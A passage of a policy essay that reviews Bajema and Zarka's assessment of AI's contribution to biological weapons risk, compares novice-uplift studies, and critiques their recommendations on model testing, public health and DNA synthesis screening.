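Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Bajema and Zarka. They argue that language models may be lowering one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge, and that a growing number of people have enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. They would therefore put the burden of proof on governments and developers, who should either show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or protect those models much better. Their data support the claim about expertise but not the one about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study handled a sample, and they acknowledge that whether the results carry over to the laboratory is an open question.

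Hong and colleagues are more sceptical. They think tests such as the virology one may overstate how much a model helps a novice, because experts write the questions in technical language and already know what to ask. A novice may not notice a wrong answer or know how to follow up a vague one. In their trial, models often gave incorrect advice during the DNA assembly task, and participants who used them chose the right materials about as often as those who did not.

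The two studies are compatible if AI has expanded access to knowledge much faster than it has improved practical ability. On that reading, Bajema and Zarka were right about complete beginners as of mid-2025. But neither study tested the people Anthropic's September judgment concerns. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and Zhang and colleagues also studied novices. People with some practical training can already do part of the physical work, and they far outnumber specialists. If AI is substantially increasing the number of capable people, it is probably doing so among this group, so a trial with them would test Bajema and Zarka's argument better than another trial with beginners.

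### The conditions for revising the assessment

Bajema and Zarka name developments that could weaken the barriers they describe. AI might combine with robotics and take over hands-on tasks. Models might also master the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, and match or exceed human knowledge in every field. AI might then advance science by itself, which would reduce the tacit knowledge needed to make a weapon. They set no measurable threshold for any of these developments, so we can only estimate how far each had progressed by December 2026.

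Robotics had made the least progress towards what their argument requires. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and three working electronic devices that the models had designed from scratch. General skill at controlling machines is a step towards meeting that requirement, but a system would also have to do delicate biological work reliably and recover when living material behaved unexpectedly.

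The condition about knowledge was largely met for questions an examiner can mark. Models far outscored virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting and did better than experts on several other biology tests. The condition was not met for scientific judgment, since work done with Mythos 5.2 scored low on feasibility.

AI had also begun to advance science by itself, at least in theoretical fields. Anthropic reported that its new models had solved two open problems in black hole physics. A theorist can check such a result by calculation, whereas a biologist usually has to run an experiment. Even when AI designed new viruses, trained scientists still had to make and test them. This condition was therefore partly met, but without the consequence Bajema and Zarka expected, because progress in theoretical physics does little to reduce the skill needed in a laboratory.

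## The biosecurity and nonproliferation measures she recommends

Bajema and Zarka end *Revolution or Evolution?* with eight recommendations. Two are mainly about nuclear risks: international norms for AI in nuclear weapons systems, and stronger nuclear safeguards and export controls. The other six are at least partly about biology. None is longer than two sentences, so much of the reasoning behind them has to come from the rest of the paper and from Bajema's work in 2018 and 2024.

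### Training and cooperation

The first proposal is AI training for diplomats and policymakers. Bajema and Zarka think these officials know too little about how AI might open new routes to WMD, and want them to discuss specific tools and data instead of AI in general. An official who knows that a chatbot and a protein model learn from different data and help different users can better judge a warning about either. Bajema's 2024 guide provides some of this training, with an appendix of exercises in using chatbots and a worksheet for finding uses of AI in non-proliferation work. Her employer, CNS, has its own AI training agenda, so it has an interest in this recommendation, though the need may still be real.

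Her second proposal is to create "communities of interest" that bring together industry, academia, government and civil society to spot new risks and share good practice. The separation between AI specialists and biologists can slow a state's weapons programme, but it also makes it harder for other governments to assess the risk.

Bajema had been moving towards this idea since 2018. In *WMD in the Digital Age*, she wrote that applying the old control mechanisms to emerging technologies was "doomed to fail" and would damage American companies' lead in the market. Cheap tools meant that rules now had to take effect at the level of the individual user. Her example was the US scheme for registering small drones. Someone planning an attack would not register, and police could not tell who owned a drone in flight, though registration could still help to separate ordinary users from suspicious ones.

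She suggested that governments bring cyber specialists into work against WMD, form partnerships with private companies, and spend more on horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new threats. She noted that Congress in particular had lacked technical expertise since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. These steps would better inform officials without restricting anyone's activities. In their later recommendations, she and Zarka again preferred such measures for biology and returned to export controls mainly for nuclear weapons, which still depend on scarce material that governments can guard.

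### Testing models against a baseline

The most developed idea is to establish a baseline of weapons-relevant capability across different frontier models and then test a wide range of models frequently. It follows from the judgment that AI's effect is evolutionary so far but could change quickly. In practice, the work would have four steps:

1. **Fix a measure.** Evaluators choose a set of tasks and a comparison group, such as novices who have only the internet.
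2. **Test current models.** The score of people using a model, minus the score of the comparison group, gives the baseline uplift.
3. **Repeat with new releases.** Evaluators keep the tasks and the type of participant the same, so that a change in the result reflects the model.
4. **Act on a change.** If uplift rises past an agreed level, developers restrict access or governments tighten other controls.

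Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices score 20 per cent on a harmless laboratory-planning test without AI and 25 per cent with a current model. The baseline uplift is 5 percentage points. If novices score 45 per cent with the next release, uplift rises to 25 points. Officials would need to have set a threshold beforehand to judge whether that is alarming. Bajema and Zarka say that regular assessment would reveal worrying trends early, but they do not specify how large a change should count as worrying or who should respond to it.

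The first step is difficult. In 2024, Bajema wrote that no reliable benchmarks existed for what AI could contribute to WMD. Researchers have since built several, but computer-based tests and laboratory trials have produced such different results that the conclusion could depend on which measure is used. The evidence can also be out of date by the time it shapes policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, reports one participant's observation that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

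The recommendation also only partly fits the paper's findings. Bajema and Zarka want evaluators to measure "uplift" in frontier models, but the experts expected trained people and well-resourced states to gain most, partly from specialised tools. A programme that tested only chatbots with novices could find no change even while AI was expanding what skilled teams could do. "A wide range of models" could include specialised biological tools, but Bajema and Zarka do not mention them here.

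In her 2024 guide, Bajema was clearer about who should do the testing. She described red teaming, in which specialists pose as adversaries and try to get harmful help from a model before its release. She considered companies' red teaming insufficient because they hired the testers as contractors under non-disclosure agreements, published only general results, and did not have to show that they had fixed the faults. She wanted independent experts to do the work, with direct oversight of the repairs, and hoped that countries would agree on common benchmarks. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since detailed results could help a weapons maker. The Federation of American Scientists reported that participants at the 2025 meeting suggested publishing the general findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels.

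### Public health and defensive uses of AI

Bajema and Zarka call for stronger public health systems as a defence against biological threats, "whether naturally occurring or deliberately engineered". Surveillance picks up an unusual cluster of illness, laboratories identify the cause, and hospitals and vaccine makers limit the damage. Doctors can do most of this before anyone knows whether the outbreak was deliberate, so the investment is useful even if no attack comes. This fits their view that the combination of ability and intent to carry out an attack has been rare. The recommendation also addresses the experts' strongest point of agreement, that AI-generated disinformation could disrupt the medical response to an attack, though it does not mention public communication.

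Detection systems can fail too. The Federation of American Scientists cites BioWatch, a US programme meant to give early warning of a biological release in a city. Naturally occurring microbes often triggered false alarms, which undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly.

Another recommendation is to use AI for non-proliferation, in monitoring, verification and compliance. Software that finds patterns for a weapons programme could also find signs of one. This is difficult in biology because the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has no formal verification system for the software to support, and a weapons laboratory may look much like a vaccine laboratory. Bajema had warned in 2024 that programmers cannot fully explain how AI systems reach their conclusions and that intruders could corrupt the training data, so she considered human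 oversight vital. A false alarm could lead one government to accuse another of a serious treaty violation.

Her last recommendation is research into technical solutions, such as tools that detect AI-generated disinformation about WMD or flag suspicious purchasing patterns. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a project of this general kind, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-generated protein designs without degrading their function. The watermark is meant to give companies that make DNA more confidence that the sequences they ship are safe. SynthID Bio is still a proof of concept, and its value would depend on how many developers adopted something similar.

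### The rules in 2024 and in late 2026

Bajema's 2024 guide also surveyed the law. She doubted that the top-down controls governments use for WMD would suit AI, because private companies lead its development and the technology is not inherently dangerous. Heavy restrictions could also mean losing its benefits. But she thought it would be hard to agree on global rules without national ones to build on.

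The United States had no general AI law, so Bajema focused on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. She explained that the order required companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to give the government their red-teaming results. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write testing standards, and the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also led to a commissioned study of models trained on biological data.

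President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. Government testing continued at NIST's AI Safety Institute, which Bajema had described as the centre of the effort and which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged CAISI and other agencies to evaluate models for biological risks, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The administration had proposed cutting the budgets of both NIST and CAISI.

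The European rules Bajema described have expanded. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024, places the strictest duties on the riskiest civilian uses, bans some and leaves military uses to national governments. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A United Nations advisory body had proposed several measures on AI, including an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and Bajema was unsure how many would go ahead. The General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

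The most important recent change for biology is in DNA synthesis screening, which neither the guide's regulatory chapter nor the eight recommendations discuss. In this screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check both the sequence and the customer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces its progress in the United States from a voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action. On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a national policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers' identities and screen their orders. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which draws on an account in *Science*.

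The policy applies only to federally funded researchers in the United States, and it gives NIST much of the work without adequate funding. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress could extend the requirement to everyone else, and the text for doing so already exists. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel initiatives. Hopkins suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to keep their American customers.

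### What the recommendations leave out

It is surprising that the paper doesn't recommend DNA synthesis screening, because its reasoning supports it. Bajema and Zarka argue that AI helps most with digital design and that the main barriers lie in physical work. Screening takes place at the step where a design becomes a physical molecule. Their survey respondents also named existing screening as one reason AI's help with acquisition would be limited. The closest recommendation, on suspicious purchasing, calls for research rather than a duty on suppliers.

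Other organisations writing at about the same time treated screening as central. The Federation of American Scientists listed it among five policy options, along with a rapid programme for measuring uplift, sustained research funding, clearer division of responsibility within government, and managed access to AI with biological abilities. Under managed access, developers would let fewer people use the riskier functions, keep records and look for unusual behaviour. The options do not represent a consensus of the experts who attended the meeting. One contributor to the report, Yong-Bee Lim, co-wrote *The Digitization of Biology* with Bajema in 2018, so the difference between the two lists does not simply reflect a division between opposing groups.

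CSIS proposed funding NIST and CAISI properly, having CAISI test biological design tools, and creating a standard screening system that assesses what a sequence does as well as whether it appears on an official list. Testing design tools would fill the gap in Bajema and Zarka's baseline testing, since these tools are the most likely to help skilled users. Managed access would fill another gap, because Bajema and Zarka count the safeguards on public models among the obstacles a weapons maker faces but recommend nothing to strengthen them.

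The recommendations in Bajema's later paper with Zarka do not mention the Biological Weapons Convention either. In 2018, Bajema had a reason to look beyond treaties, because she was worried about small groups and individuals. The later paper reported that capable states stood to gain most from AI, and treaties bind states, so the convention should have become more relevant to its recommendations.

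Bajema and Zarka call intent "a decisive factor" that national and global policies can mitigate, but again none of the eight items directly addresses an actor's decision to seek a biological weapon. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat attribution, or identifying who was responsible for an attack, as a form of deterrence. A government that expects to be identified has a reason not to attack, particularly if it had planned the covert or deniable operations that Bajema and Zarka describe. Attribution would probably be less of a deterrent to a group that wants public credit.

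Bajema and Zarka's recommendations also lack targets that anyone could check, because they include no deadline, quantity or responsible agency. By contrast, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) give measurable goals for DNA security by 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. More than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

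There is still a good case for their broader approach. They were writing for diplomats concerned with three kinds of weapon, and a detailed rule about one technology can go out of date quickly. Screening protects only one part of the supply chain, while good hospitals help against a pathogen from any source. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point about the November policy. She considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more resources for vaccines and hospital preparedness, as 王 reported. Strong public health may also reduce the intent to attack, because an attacker has less to gain from an outbreak that doctors can contain.

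However, this is an argument for funding both public health and screening. The Federation of American Scientists divides defences into those applied to AI models, those applied to suppliers and services such as DNA synthesis, and those that limit harm once prevention has failed. Bajema and Zarka's testing programme would inform the first group, and their public health proposal belongs to the last. For suppliers, they propose only research into spotting suspicious purchases, although an official who accepted their account of where the barriers are would have good reason to start with suppliers.
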